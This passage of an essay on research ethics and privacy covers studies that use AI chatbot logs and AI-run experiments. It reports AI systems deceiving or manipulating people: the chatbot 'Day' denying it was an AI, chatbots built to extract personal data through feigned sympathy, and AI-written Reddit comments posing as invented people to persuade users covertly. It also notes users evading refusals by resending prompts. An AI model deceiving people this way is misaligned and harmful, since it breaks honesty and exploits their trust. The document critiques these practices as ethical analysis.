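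Providers hold by far the most conversations. Anthropic studies its users' chats through a system called Clio, in which AI models report patterns so that analysts can study the data indirectly. OpenAI has also published usage studies. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites one that counted 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. At that rate, ChatGPT would receive in about a minute and a half as many messages as WildChat's users sent in almost 13 months.

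| Source | Who receives the conversations | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Anyone | Free access in exchange for data, with two agreements to publication |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Anyone | Acceptance of terms of use that allow release |
| ShareGPT | Visitors to the site, then people training and studying models | The user's decision to share a conversation |
| Conversations indexed in 2025 | Anyone with a search engine | None that the user knowingly accepted |
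| Paid donation | A named research team | Consent to research, payment and restricted access |
| Providers' own studies | The provider, while the public gets summaries | The provider's terms |

WildChat's users gave the clearest permission for publication. A researcher who collected the indexed conversations would be relying on a mistake by the people who wrote them, even though the pages were open to everyone.

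### What the logs contain

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) looked for personal disclosures in WildChat's English conversations and compared them with those in ShareGPT. Tran and colleagues list email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations among the details in such archives. Zhao and colleagues had already used software to mask names, phone numbers and similar details in WildChat in at least ten languages, but it missed some. The researchers who found these told WildChat's creators, who removed more.

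Masking doesn't remove sensitive subjects. Together, two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, and 88.5% of the toxic messages OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's filter flagged about 54,000 of the million conversations, including 863 for self-harm. *Trust No Bot* warns that how WildChat collected data may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests, so these rates may be higher than among chatbot users in general.

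Fiction is also common. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used an AI model to help sort 573,453 English conversations from WildChat's first release. They found that 34% asked for some kind of fiction and 10% were sexually explicit. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% were responsible for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%.

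Research on donated histories is less likely to surprise the people who supplied them, but the histories are no less personal. Over four months in 2025, at least 1,558 (59%) of Wang and colleagues' 2,626 donors discussed health with a chatbot, and at least 1,745 (66%) discussed money. A single donor's file may show both, along with everything else she asked that summer.

### Linking one writer's stories

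The drop from 34% to 7.1% shows why researchers want to know which conversations came from the same person. WildChat replaces each internet address with a code that stays the same whenever the address appears. But several people can share an address, and one person may use different addresses at home and at work. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Hicke and Tomlinson studied how people's use of chatbots changes over time, using Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, which identify users by their logins and cookies but cannot be made public. When they repeated their analysis on WildChat, they found WildChat far less reliable for identifying individual users.

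Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, tried to solve the problem by comparing what people wrote. Their September study examines how people revise their requests for stories. They used an AI model to find 275,635 English story prompts, from 14,404 addresses, in a later WildChat release of 4,743,336 conversations. Of these prompts, 43.5% were explicit, a label that covered sexual, fetish and body-humour content.

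To find versions of the same story, they took the opening of each prompt and listed every run of three consecutive words. They then measured how similar two prompts were:

```
similarity = runs found in both prompts / runs found in either prompt
```

If two prompts have 100 different runs each and share 80, they have 120 different runs in total, so their similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Deshmukh and colleagues connected any two prompts that scored at least 0.5. All prompts connected to each other, directly or through other prompts, formed one cluster.

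Many clusters contained prompts from several addresses. Different people may have copied a prompt from the same forum or Discord group, but Deshmukh and colleagues thought it simpler to assume that one person had changed networks or used a VPN, a service that hides a user's address behind another one. They therefore merged the addresses and treated each merged group as one "inferred user". This gave them 2,604 inferred users with at least two similar prompts.

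Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs of prompts, and their judgments agreed with the clustering every time. This is good evidence that the method finds versions of the same prompt, but it can't show that one person wrote all the versions. The most active inferred user had 5,560 groups of revised prompts, which could be the work of one very persistent writer or of several people using the same template.

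Tracing stories across conversations did produce findings that earlier methods would have missed. Of the prompts that revised an earlier one, 94.2% revised one from a different conversation. After the model refused a request, people sometimes sent it again unchanged. Among users who tried both ways, this worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one. A developer who examined each conversation separately wouldn't see how often people get around a refusal by starting a new conversation.

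### The researchers' reasons and safeguards

Deshmukh and colleagues decided that their study did not need review by an ethics board. They were analysing existing data and had no contact with the users, who had explicitly agreed to publication and research. In their view, the users therefore had no reasonable expectation of privacy, and the work did not involve human subjects as American rules define them.

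The researchers still accepted a duty to weigh risks and benefits. They argue that the public needs to know how people really use chatbots, especially for activities that may be addictive, and that outsiders can't verify the summaries companies publish. They also acknowledge that the conversations often contain private details and that their linking was an additional step.

The researchers' safeguards were substantial. They did not try to identify anyone, and they paraphrased every example. They used the newest version of WildChat, which leaves out people who have asked to be removed. Their release contains conversation numbers and labels but no text, so anyone who wants to read the prompts must get them from WildChat.

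Their argument about expectations is strong when applied to publication. Someone who has clicked "OK" on a screen about publishing her data can hardly expect it to stay secret. But she might expect strangers to read each of her conversations without expecting anyone to work out which ones came from the same person.

The American definition also covers researchers who generate identifiable private information, which linking might do if a combined history revealed who wrote it. Deshmukh and colleagues avoided looking for identifying details. This protected the writers, but it also left the researchers unable to tell whether any linked history had become identifiable. An ethics board could have asked someone to check a small sample for this under strict confidentiality.

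### Whether consent to publication covers linking

Listing the flows separates what users agreed to from what happened later. The subject throughout is the person who wrote the prompts.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The writer | The WildChat team and OpenAI | Prompts and connection details | Data in exchange for free access |
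| Publication | The WildChat team | Anyone | Masked conversations, coded address, state or region, browser details | Two agreements to publication |
| Linking | No new sender, since the researchers infer it | Deshmukh and colleagues | Which addresses probably belong to one writer | No stated term |
| Second release | Deshmukh and colleagues | Anyone | Conversation numbers and labels | Text available only through WildChat |

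The agreement gives some support to linking conversations, since it allowed research and mentioned technical details about the user's connection. Researchers routinely count how often the same participant appears, and even without software, a reader who saw two nearly identical stories would suspect that one person wrote both. WildChat also gives each IP address a constant code, which already groups the conversations from that address.

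Linking conversations from different IP addresses goes further. The agreement Zhao and colleagues describe covers collection, use, publication and storage, but not linking. They acknowledge that researchers might be able to link one user's conversations and say they don't provide such links themselves, but few people who used the free chatbot are likely to have read their paper. They also presented the lack of accounts as a way to ensure anonymity, and some users may have used a VPN specifically to keep their conversations from being linked.

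The choice of context matters too. In an anonymous study, unlike one with named participants, someone who hands in two questionnaires wouldn't expect the researcher to compare the handwriting. If the chatbot was more like a private notebook for drafting stories, the user would expect such comparisons even less. In either context, her consent covers publication and ordinary analysis of each conversation, and probably the grouping of conversations under one address. It doesn't clearly cover joining addresses, so that step is a prima facie violation.

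Whether linking addresses is justified depends first on what it adds. In this study it added little directly, because the prompts it joined were already near copies of each other. The greater risk comes from everything else sent from the same addresses. Suppose a woman uses one address to revise a job application and another to write explicit stories, and a version of one of the stories appears under both. Anyone who links the two addresses can read her stories beside her employment history. If the second address instead belonged to a stranger, and both people had copied the same prompt from a forum, linking the addresses would attach the stranger's stories to her.

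Location can make this worse. WildChat publishes a country and state or region for each address. About 16% of the addresses in the first release are in Russia and 10% in China, and Gupta and colleagues note that some users may come from countries where ChatGPT is banned. If a writer uses a VPN that makes her appear to be in Germany, but once connected without it, linking could connect the conversations that seem to come from Germany to the region where she lives, which is a greater risk if she writes political satire than if she writes fantasy.

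The benefits go mainly to researchers, developers and the public, while the writers bear the risk. But the research serves the purpose of the archive the writers agreed to join, and it would be very hard to do independently from the providers' summaries. Some of it also requires knowledge about individuals. Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether people spend longer revising explicit stories by comparing explicit and other stories by the same inferred user. They found that the explicit groups were 1.78 times as large.

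The research team therefore seems justified in linking addresses internally, given its limited use of the links and its other safeguards. Publishing which addresses belong together would be harder to justify, because few readers need that information to check the findings. A released group of prompts that contains several addresses reveals the link even without a user number. The team could split those groups before release, but this would offer only partial protection, because its code is public and anyone with the archive could repeat the linking.

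### Two other ethics statements

In a study released three months earlier, Gupta and colleagues also linked addresses. They merged two addresses only if both were in the same state and had sent similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. This rule makes some false matches less likely and would not link a VPN address in Germany to a home address in China. They acknowledge that it can still merge different people who use the same template.

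They discuss the ethical trade-off more openly than Deshmukh and colleagues do. They wonder how many users read or understood the agreement, and they accept that some risk of harm may remain. They rely on the users' explicit consent and on the urgent need to understand what people do with chatbots. In a footnote, they say they did not seek ethics approval because the data was already public.

Their examples protect users less than their discussion suggests. One figure reproduces successive versions of a user's story, with dates and times. A reader could search the archive for the wording, find the coded address and read other conversations from that address. The later study, which Antoniak and Walsh also worked on, paraphrased its examples.

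Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, studied which features of sales conversations go with a purchase at a Chinese matchmaking company whose customers are parents seeking partners for their adult children. Most of the conversations were with human agents and some were with an AI agent. For their main analysis, they used an AI model to score 60 of the conversations with human agents, chosen from a pool of 59,316.

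Chen and colleagues removed names, phone numbers and locations. Their study relied on the company's user agreement and had no ethics review, although they think it might have qualified for an exemption. But they write that "blanket ToS consent does not constitute informed consent for research publication". They also say that elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure deserve particular care, and recommend formal review for future studies.

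Chen and colleagues identify the right problem, but they still lacked permission to use the conversations. A parent describes her son's job and his hopes for marriage so that a consultant can find him a partner. The son, a mentioned person, may not know about the conversation. The study used such conversations to learn how to sell more effectively. The company was already exchanging messages with its customers and could have asked some of them for permission, whereas WildChat's users are almost impossible to contact.

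Their point about terms of service also applies to LMSYS-Chat-1M, though less strongly, because most of the people in the dataset had come to try out models on a site run by researchers. Accepting terms is better evidence of consent when the service's purpose makes the later use easy to foresee.

### What each remedy costs

Researchers have several ways to make such studies more acceptable, and each one changes a different part of the flow.

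| Remedy | Parameter it changes | Main cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Information type | Researchers may be unable to tell one busy user from many |
| Aggregate-only analysis | Recipient and information type | Outsiders can't check the findings or ask new questions |
| Gated access | Recipient, and the transmission principle if users must accept conditions | Fewer people can repeat the work |
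| Fresh consent | Transmission principle | Many writers can't be reached, and those who agree may be unusual |
| Deletion on request | Transmission principle | The data changes, so exact repetition becomes harder |

Removing names does little harm to most studies. Removing the coded addresses too would prevent researchers from linking conversations by address, but it would also hide how active some people are. Without the codes, Gupta and colleagues could not have shown how much of the fiction came from a few prolific users. A compromise is to replace the codes with new ones each month, which would allow short-term counting but make it harder to build a long history of any one user. It wouldn't stop anyone from matching distinctive text.

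Researchers can also rewrite what people said. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots' social behaviour with 322 real opening messages from WildChat and 647 rewritten ones. The rewriting was meant to vary the test cases, not to protect privacy, but the results help to show what research loses when messages are rewritten. Across 26 models, the rates of bad behaviour on the two sets were closely correlated (0.92, where 1 is perfect). Rewritten text may therefore be good enough for comparing models, though it would be useless for studying how people revise their own words.

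Under aggregate-only analysis, few people outside the company ever see a conversation, so the public must trust the company's choice of categories. Gupta and colleagues found that erotic content made up a tenth of the English conversations they examined in WildChat, and they point out that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention it. The companies may have included it under a broader heading, and their users may write less of it than WildChat's do, but outsiders can't check. Keeping the logs inside the company also doesn't limit the linking of a person's conversations, because a provider with user logins can link them more reliably than any researcher using WildChat.

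A gate restricts who can read the logs and can require readers to promise not to identify anyone. WildChat's open release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. Deshmukh and colleagues used the full version and thank one of WildChat's creators for help with access. WildChat's labels mark 67.9% of their story prompts as toxic, so with only the open release they would have lost about two thirds of their material. But a gate does little good if someone later builds an easier way to reach the conversations. *WildVis* (2024) describes a search tool for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that can also show patterns in one user's conversations. Such a tool helps researchers who can't program, and anyone curious about a particular person. An early version received over 18,000 visits from 962 addresses in two months.

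Of these remedies, only fresh consent can give researchers permission to link conversations. They can rarely get it for old logs without accounts, but they can collect new logs by donation. A donor hands over her history as a single file, so she knows that the researchers will see her conversations together. Wang and colleagues had about one donor for every 78 addresses in WildChat's first release, yet those donors supplied more than 1.1 million prompts, so the study gave up relatively little in quantity. However, it cost money, it reached only people willing to sell their histories, and other researchers can't freely inspect the data.

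Deletion on request gives a writer some control after publication. Deshmukh and colleagues release no text, so people who download their files after WildChat removes a conversation can't recover it. *Eudaimonia* publishes its messages separately, so removing them from WildChat would not automatically remove them there. The right to deletion is also of little use to someone who doesn't know that she is in the archive. Without an account, she would have to search for her own words, perhaps with *WildVis*, and persuade the WildChat team that she wrote them.

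The most useful combination for a study like the one on story prompts would be to link addresses only inside the team, split, before release, any group that reveals a link, and destroy the list of merged addresses once the analysis is finished. A team that wanted to follow people's depression through months of conversations should use donated histories instead, because the study's value would come from the personal history itself and those people should have the chance to refuse.

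## Worked case: studies in which participants knowingly talk with an AI system

Researchers who invite people to talk with an AI system can ask for consent first, which those who study old logs rarely can. The difficulty is that the system they are studying also collects the data. Unlike a questionnaire, which asks everyone the same questions, a chatbot bases each question on the previous answer and may sound sympathetic while asking it. Participants therefore can't know what they will end up discussing when they sign the consent form.

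### Interviews without a human interviewer

Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert person. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI system asked more than twice as many questions and drew roughly 65% more text from each student. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes a pilot of the same design, attributes the difference to the time human interviewers need to formulate a question. The students in that pilot knew whether they were talking with a person or an AI system.

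Only students in the AI group skipped questions. People may find it easier to refuse a machine, which would be good for consent, but these students also had twice as many questions to skip. The researchers hosted the AI system's small model locally, so no outside provider needed to receive the answers. The quality of the interviews is less certain, and *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) lists shallow follow-up questions, misunderstandings and summaries that omit details among the possible faults.

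The AI company Anthropic has run much larger studies with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of its Claude model. Anthropic (2025) first tested it on professionals, in conversations of 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with Claude users in December 2025. An Anthropic help page gives the terms for sessions since March 2026.

| Interviews | Participants | What Anthropic told them |
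|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 2025 | 1,250 people from crowdwork sites: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 in creative work and 125 scientists | It would analyse the interviews for research and publish the transcripts |
| Claude users, December 2025 | 80,508 people in 159 countries | It would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details |
| Claude users since 23 March 2026 | Users of the free, Pro and Max versions | It may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude, compare their interviews over time, and share answers with selected researchers or journalists, depending on choices they make in the session |

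In the stress study, the university and the provider are separate recipients, but in these interviews Anthropic is both researcher and provider. The recipient is therefore easy to name, and a transcript that a participant posted as *Interview with Claude* (2025) opens with a statement that the interviewer is an AI from Anthropic doing research. The purposes are harder to separate, because Anthropic's supplemental privacy policy allows it to use answers for both research and model training. A participant who wants to inform the public about her fear of losing her job may also be helping to improve a product. Customers expect a company to learn from interviews about its product, but they would not expect this of a university.

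The follow-up questions also led participants to more personal subjects. Many of the December participants began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. Others described grief, and a Ukrainian soldier wrote about being close to death. Anthropic had told participants that it might publish what they said, but someone who expected a ten-minute interview about software may not have considered whether she wanted an account of her mother's death published.

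Good human interviewers ask such questions too. But a human interviewer who hears about a death can pause, ask whether to leave it out of the record, and call the participant the next day. An AI interviewer will do these things only if someone has designed the study that way.

### A promise to forget

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether people are more comfortable with a chatbot that says it will forget them. They had 127 Americans talk with one of two chatbots twice, about a day apart. One introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation. The other introduced itself as a companion that would remember it, and displayed the first conversation above the second. In one session the chatbot asked about hobbies and tastes, and in the other about loneliness and painful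 losses. Half the participants got the questions about loneliness and loss first.

Those participants rated their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion. When the hobbies came first, comfort no longer differed significantly, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion (5.7 against 4.8). People wrote somewhat more to the stranger, 84 words on average against 71, but the difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore evidence that the promise made people more comfortable, but only weak evidence that it made them write more. The researchers did not examine what people disclosed.

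The promise was true of the chatbot's behaviour but misleading about the study, because Cox and colleagues logged everything participants typed, for debugging and to count words, though they didn't read it. They also used a commercial model, GPT-4o, to acknowledge people's answers. One participant who had talked with the stranger felt able to be honest because "my thoughts were not collected and saved". The researchers had applied a different transmission principle from the one that person had accepted.

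An ethics board approved the study, and the harm was probably small because nobody read the logs. The team could still have kept more of its promise by running the word count in each participant's browser and storing only the totals.

### What sympathy and memory change

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or to one of three kinds designed to ask for personal details. The first simply asked, the second answered the person's question before asking, and the third also offered sympathy, stories about other people and assurances of confidentiality.

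More than 90% of the people who talked with the prying chatbots disclosed personal data. When the researchers instead used a form to ask for such data, offering a more personalised chat in return, only 24% gave any. People disclosed more to the sympathetic chatbots than to the ordinary ones, and trusted the two about equally.

Participants gave the sympathetic chatbots less information than they gave the two blunter kinds, although all three kinds asked for it about equally often. Asking seems to have determined how much people said, while sympathy affected how much they protected themselves. People can protect themselves without ending the conversation by giving false details, such as a false name, and those who felt at ease seldom did this. Of the 40 participants who the researchers confirmed had given false details, 33 had talked with the blunter chatbots and only four with the sympathetic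 ones.

Zhan and colleagues at first told participants only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. Explaining its full purpose beforehand would have made the experiment nearly useless. They limited the harm by explaining the purpose afterwards, letting people withdraw their data, and running the models on university computers so that no commercial provider received what participants had revealed.

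Participants may disclose more as a trial goes on. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study with repeated sessions, the chatbot's memory made no difference to how much people thought they disclosed. But the number of disclosures in the logs rose from session to session, slightly faster with memory on. Both effects were small, but they suggest that a research team can't rely on participants to notice when they have begun to say more.

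The amount of personal data people disclose also varies with the purpose of the conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in more than 35% of turns when people used ChatGPT as a companion, and in 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. The chatbot's manner may not have caused this difference, since people who want company have good reason to talk about themselves. Either way, researchers should expect a companion trial to produce more sensitive logs than a trial of a writing assistant.

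### A month with "Day"

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) studied how people and a human-like chatbot share control of a conversation. For about a month, 22 adults talked with a chatbot called Day. The study required each participant to talk with it for 40 minutes, but they averaged 3.4 hours.

The consent form said that Day was an AI chatbot that mimicked human behaviour and that others might analyse the logs. The researchers also told participants to talk as if they were in a coffee shop where anyone might overhear. They did not mention that Day was following a strategy. In some weeks it pursued each subject in depth, and in others it changed the subject often. Before each session, a second model updated a profile of the participant and set goals for the conversation.

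The researchers had also instructed Day to present itself as human. When a participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI, contradicting the consent form.

In the final interview, participants read anonymised excerpts from other people's conversations. The researchers then showed participants their own profiles and the strategies, explained the deception and offered them the chance to withdraw. Afterwards, 12 of the 22 wanted to be able to set limits, such as telling Day to stop probing on days when they were tired. The researchers also used the transcripts in a second study, about people's values.

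This form disclosed more about possible readers than many do, but a month of friendly conversation could weaken its warning. One woman told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends, and said that Day "can take my secrets to the grave". The researchers had the transcript and were showing excerpts from such transcripts to other participants.

Yun and colleagues kept the strategies secret because people who knew about them would have behaved differently. That is a good reason in a study of how people perceive a chatbot's intentions, but it is a weaker justification for having Day deny that it was an AI. The researchers had already told everyone the truth in the form, and they could have compared the strategies without the denial.

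### Voice assistants in older people's homes

Suppose a university puts voice assistants in the homes of thirty people over 75 who live alone, to learn whether a daily conversation makes them less lonely. We can learn little about this group from the chatbot experiments, because their participants were much younger. The average age was 36 in the study by Cox and colleagues and 24 in Day's study. Some interviewees in the empathy study avoided voice conversations because they found they were more likely to reveal things by accident when speaking. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that speakers at the 2026 symposium identified geriatric care as one of the settings where people have limited control over where their information goes.

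A device in the living room also picks up speech from people who never joined the study. A daughter may discuss her mother's savings, or a visiting nurse may read out a blood pressure. They send information and may also be its subjects, but they have not consented. Most assistants wait for a wake word, but they sometimes mistake another word for it. Cameras would add to the problem. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), 24 students talked with an AI agent in ten daily sessions while their webcams recorded sound and video. In a shared home, the recording could include anyone who walked past.

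Silence can also reveal information. If a woman who says good morning to the device at seven every day says nothing until noon, the system may infer that she is ill. Her daughter might reasonably want an alert, but the same alert would also reveal a night her mother had spent elsewhere, and full access to the logs would let the daughter read her mother's complaints about her. The team should ask each resident which relatives may receive which kinds of news, rather than assume that family members may receive everything.

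Some residents may lose the ability to understand the study while it is going on. A researcher should visit regularly, explain the study again and ask whether the resident wants to continue. A relative's permission, even where the law accepts it, shouldn't override the resident's objection. If she unplugs the device, the team should treat that as a refusal until someone has asked her about it. The device also needs a mute switch that she can use easily and a card beside it with information for visitors.

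### When a technique goes beyond the consent form

Warmth and follow-up questions are part of ordinary interviewing, so using them isn't wrong in itself. Two useful questions are what the participant believed when she spoke and whether the study made that belief true. In the forgetting experiment, some participants were open because they thought nobody was keeping a record of what they said. That belief was false and the researchers' script had encouraged it, so the consent form did not cover what the researchers obtained from them.

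A chatbot's sympathy is harder to judge because it may create no definite belief, and a participant may just enjoy a kind reply. But if the chatbot's manner leads her to think the conversation is confidential when a research team will read it, the team has obtained her words on false terms.

A follow-up question can go too far even when the participant has no false beliefs about the exchange. Suppose she agreed to discuss software but ends up describing a bereavement. She knows what she is saying and to whom, but the type of information has changed, so the team should check that she still wants it in the study.

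People often have several reasons for speaking, and researchers can't observe those reasons directly, but a pilot can offer some evidence of them. Afterwards, the team can explain the full design to ten pilot participants, including anything it concealed, and ask which parts of their conversations they would take back. If several want the same kind of remark removed, the team needs to change the form or the chatbot before the main study.

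### Five choices for the protocol

| Choice | Flow it governs | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What to say about the provider | The participant's words to the company that runs the model | Asked who has her words, she names only the university |
| When to renew consent | New and more intimate subjects, from participant to team | At the end, people say they revealed more than they meant to |
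| Whether memory is on | Facts from one session to the next, and then into the logs | The chatbot raises an old remark and the participant becomes guarded |
| Who reads signs of crisis | A message about danger, from participant to a named person and perhaps to emergency services | An urgent message waits unread, or police visit someone who was joking |
| What withdrawal deletes | Every copy that the earlier flows have created | The team can't find her data, or discovers a copy it had forgotten |

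Reminders about the company that provides the model inform participants but may also make them more guarded. A reasonable compromise is to explain the company's role at enrolment and keep one line about it on the chat page. If the team runs its own model instead, as Rogers and Carlsen did, it should first test how the model responds to a distressed person, because a small model may respond badly.

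**Renewed consent.** Asking a participant to renew consent right after a painful disclosure can feel like a rebuke. Software could choose a better moment, but only by monitoring how intimate the conversation was, which creates another inference about the participant. A fixed schedule is simpler. In the stress study, the team could show each participant her week's conversations on Thursday and let her remove passages before the Friday transfer. The remaining data would be less complete, probably on the most sensitive subjects, so the team should report how many passages participants removed.

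**Memory.** A companion without memory may be a poor imitation of the products people use, and participants in *Tailored to you* found the chatbot less creepy when it used memory. But memory may lead participants to disclose things slightly faster, and the chatbot can repeat a fact at the wrong moment. Most users interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) managed their AI companion's memory by being careful about what they said, and such caution would also distort a study. The team should leave memory off unless the study is about memory or companionship. If the chatbot starts afresh each time, the team must make clear to participants that this doesn't mean the study keeps no records.

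**Signs of crisis.** A team that invites people to talk about distress has a duty to plan for danger, but a participant may have chosen a chatbot because she thought it would not tell anyone. Software that scans for danger will also produce many false alarms. Suppose sixty people each have one conversation a day for 28 days, for a total of 1,680 conversations, and four of these contain a real sign of danger. If the software catches all four but wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it will flag about 54 conversations, and only about one in thirteen of those will contain a real sign of danger.

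The software therefore shouldn't call emergency services itself. A clinician can read two flagged conversations a day, telephone the participant, and call for help if she can't reach someone who seems to be in immediate danger. The Friday transfer is too late for this, so flagged messages need a separate, faster route. If the team can't pay for cover at night, it must tell participants which hours are covered and give them a crisis number.

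Researchers cannot rely on a provider's own checks to help participants in distress. Anthropic says its Trust and Safety team may review interviews flagged under its usage policy, and its supplemental policy includes protecting people's safety among the reasons for using their data. But Anthropic does not promise in either statement that anyone will contact a participant in distress.

**Withdrawal.** Removing names early protects people but can make it impossible to delete their data later. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 conversations between chatbots that teachers had set up and end users, mostly students. The users consented first but needed no accounts, so a student who changed her mind would have trouble showing which conversation was hers, just as a WildChat user would. A team can solve this by giving each participant a random code to quote later instead of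 her name.

Other copies are harder to withdraw. Anthropic may store its December interviews for up to five years, according to a company help page that appears to cover them. Yun and colleagues used one set of transcripts in two studies, so a participant in such a project needs to know whether withdrawing from one study also removes her from the other. Nobody can take back an excerpt once another participant has read it.

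Once the team publishes its data, it loses most of its control over them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists in Anthropic's release to specific published works. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks, though they had no list of true identities to check the matches against. The team should therefore wait some weeks after the study before releasing anything, and announce the last date on which participants can withdraw completely.

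For a text study with memory off, part of the consent form might read:

> You will talk with a computer program that runs on [company]'s model. It may sound friendly and ask about things you did not expect to discuss. You can skip any question. The program does not remember earlier conversations, but we keep a record of every one, and [company] keeps its own copy for [period]. Every Thursday you can remove passages before our researchers read them. The one exception is that software looks for signs that someone is in danger, and a nurse reads those messages between [hours]. She may phone you. If she cannot reach you and thinks your life is at risk, she may call emergency services. At other times, the number to call is [number]. You can leave whenever you like. If you leave by [date], we will delete our copy and any notes about you. We will ask [company] to delete its copy, but we cannot check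 that it has. After that date we cannot withdraw what we have published.

A researcher should go through the passage with each participant and ask her to say in her own words who will have a copy. In the home study, the researcher should read the passage aloud, add what the device may record from visitors, and name the relatives who will receive alerts.

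## Worked case: undisclosed AI in an online community

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich experimented on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum. They used accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary members to post comments written by AI models. Unlike people who join a chatbot study, the users did not know they were being studied.

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025). Its rules banned AI-generated comments.

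### What the researchers did

The researchers, who have not published their names, described their method in a short write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They replied to 1,061 posts and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the winner in a knockout tournament. The researchers say one of them read every comment to check that it was harmless.

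The Decoder reported 1,783 comments, while the archive that the moderators later released contains 1,532 from 33 accounts. Many comments were written as if by invented people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the archived comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity for the writer.

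### The review, the complaint and the outcome

An ethics committee at the university had considered the plan in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants "as much as possible" and comply fully with Reddit's rules. In their own write-up, the researchers say only that the committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

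The university also says that the lead researcher started the experiment after leaving in September 2024, and that responsibility therefore lies with the researchers. Its ethics commission nevertheless gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. They also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. One of their complaints, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, was that the researchers had added personalisation without a new ethics review. The commission replied that the project yielded important insights, that its risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers eventually decided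 not to publish.

The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, that the topic mattered enough to society to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that the setting was ethical because members of r/changemyview ask others to argue with them. They later issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology".

### From a debating post to a profile

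The personalised condition is the part of the experiment that contextual integrity handles best.

| Parameter | On the forum | In the personalised condition |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The poster | The same poster |
| Sender | The poster | The researchers' software, which collected the posting history |
| Recipient | Other members and anyone else who reads the forum | The researchers, and probably the companies that ran the models |
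| Information type | Opinions and remarks | Five inferred traits |
| Transmission principle | Members speak openly so that others can answer them | Nobody tells the poster, and the profile serves to change her mind |

Reddit shows a member's past comments to anyone who clicks on her name, and members do look one another up. The researchers could cite this in their defence, and they also stressed that they used only broad traits. Both points are true, but they concern how visible and how detailed the information was. Suppose a woman posts that cities should ban large dogs. A curious opponent might glance at her recent comments and learn that she has a toddler. The software read a hundred of them, estimated her ethnicity and politics, and passed the result to a program tasked with finding the words most likely to persuade her. She had written those comments to take part in other conversations,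 and she could not look up her opponent in return because he did not exist.

This is a prima facie violation, so the question is whether the study's aims could justify it. The public has an interest in knowing whether AI systems persuade people better when they know something about them, and earlier laboratory experiments had suggested that they do. But the researchers learned very little from the profiles. Personalised comments won deltas 18.0% of the time and generic ones 16.8%. If the 478 posts in the analysis were split evenly between the conditions, the difference amounts to about two posts, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. The result is consistent with a useful gain from profiling, no gain, or a loss.

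The study's aims do not justify the profiling. Nobody could have known the result beforehand, so a fair judgment of the decision has to consider what the researchers did know. They knew that they could put the same question to volunteers who had agreed to supply their age and politics. They also knew that the forum exists so that people can test their opinions against other people's, and members have less reason to speak frankly if their remarks are used to influence them.

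### What remains wrong without the profiles

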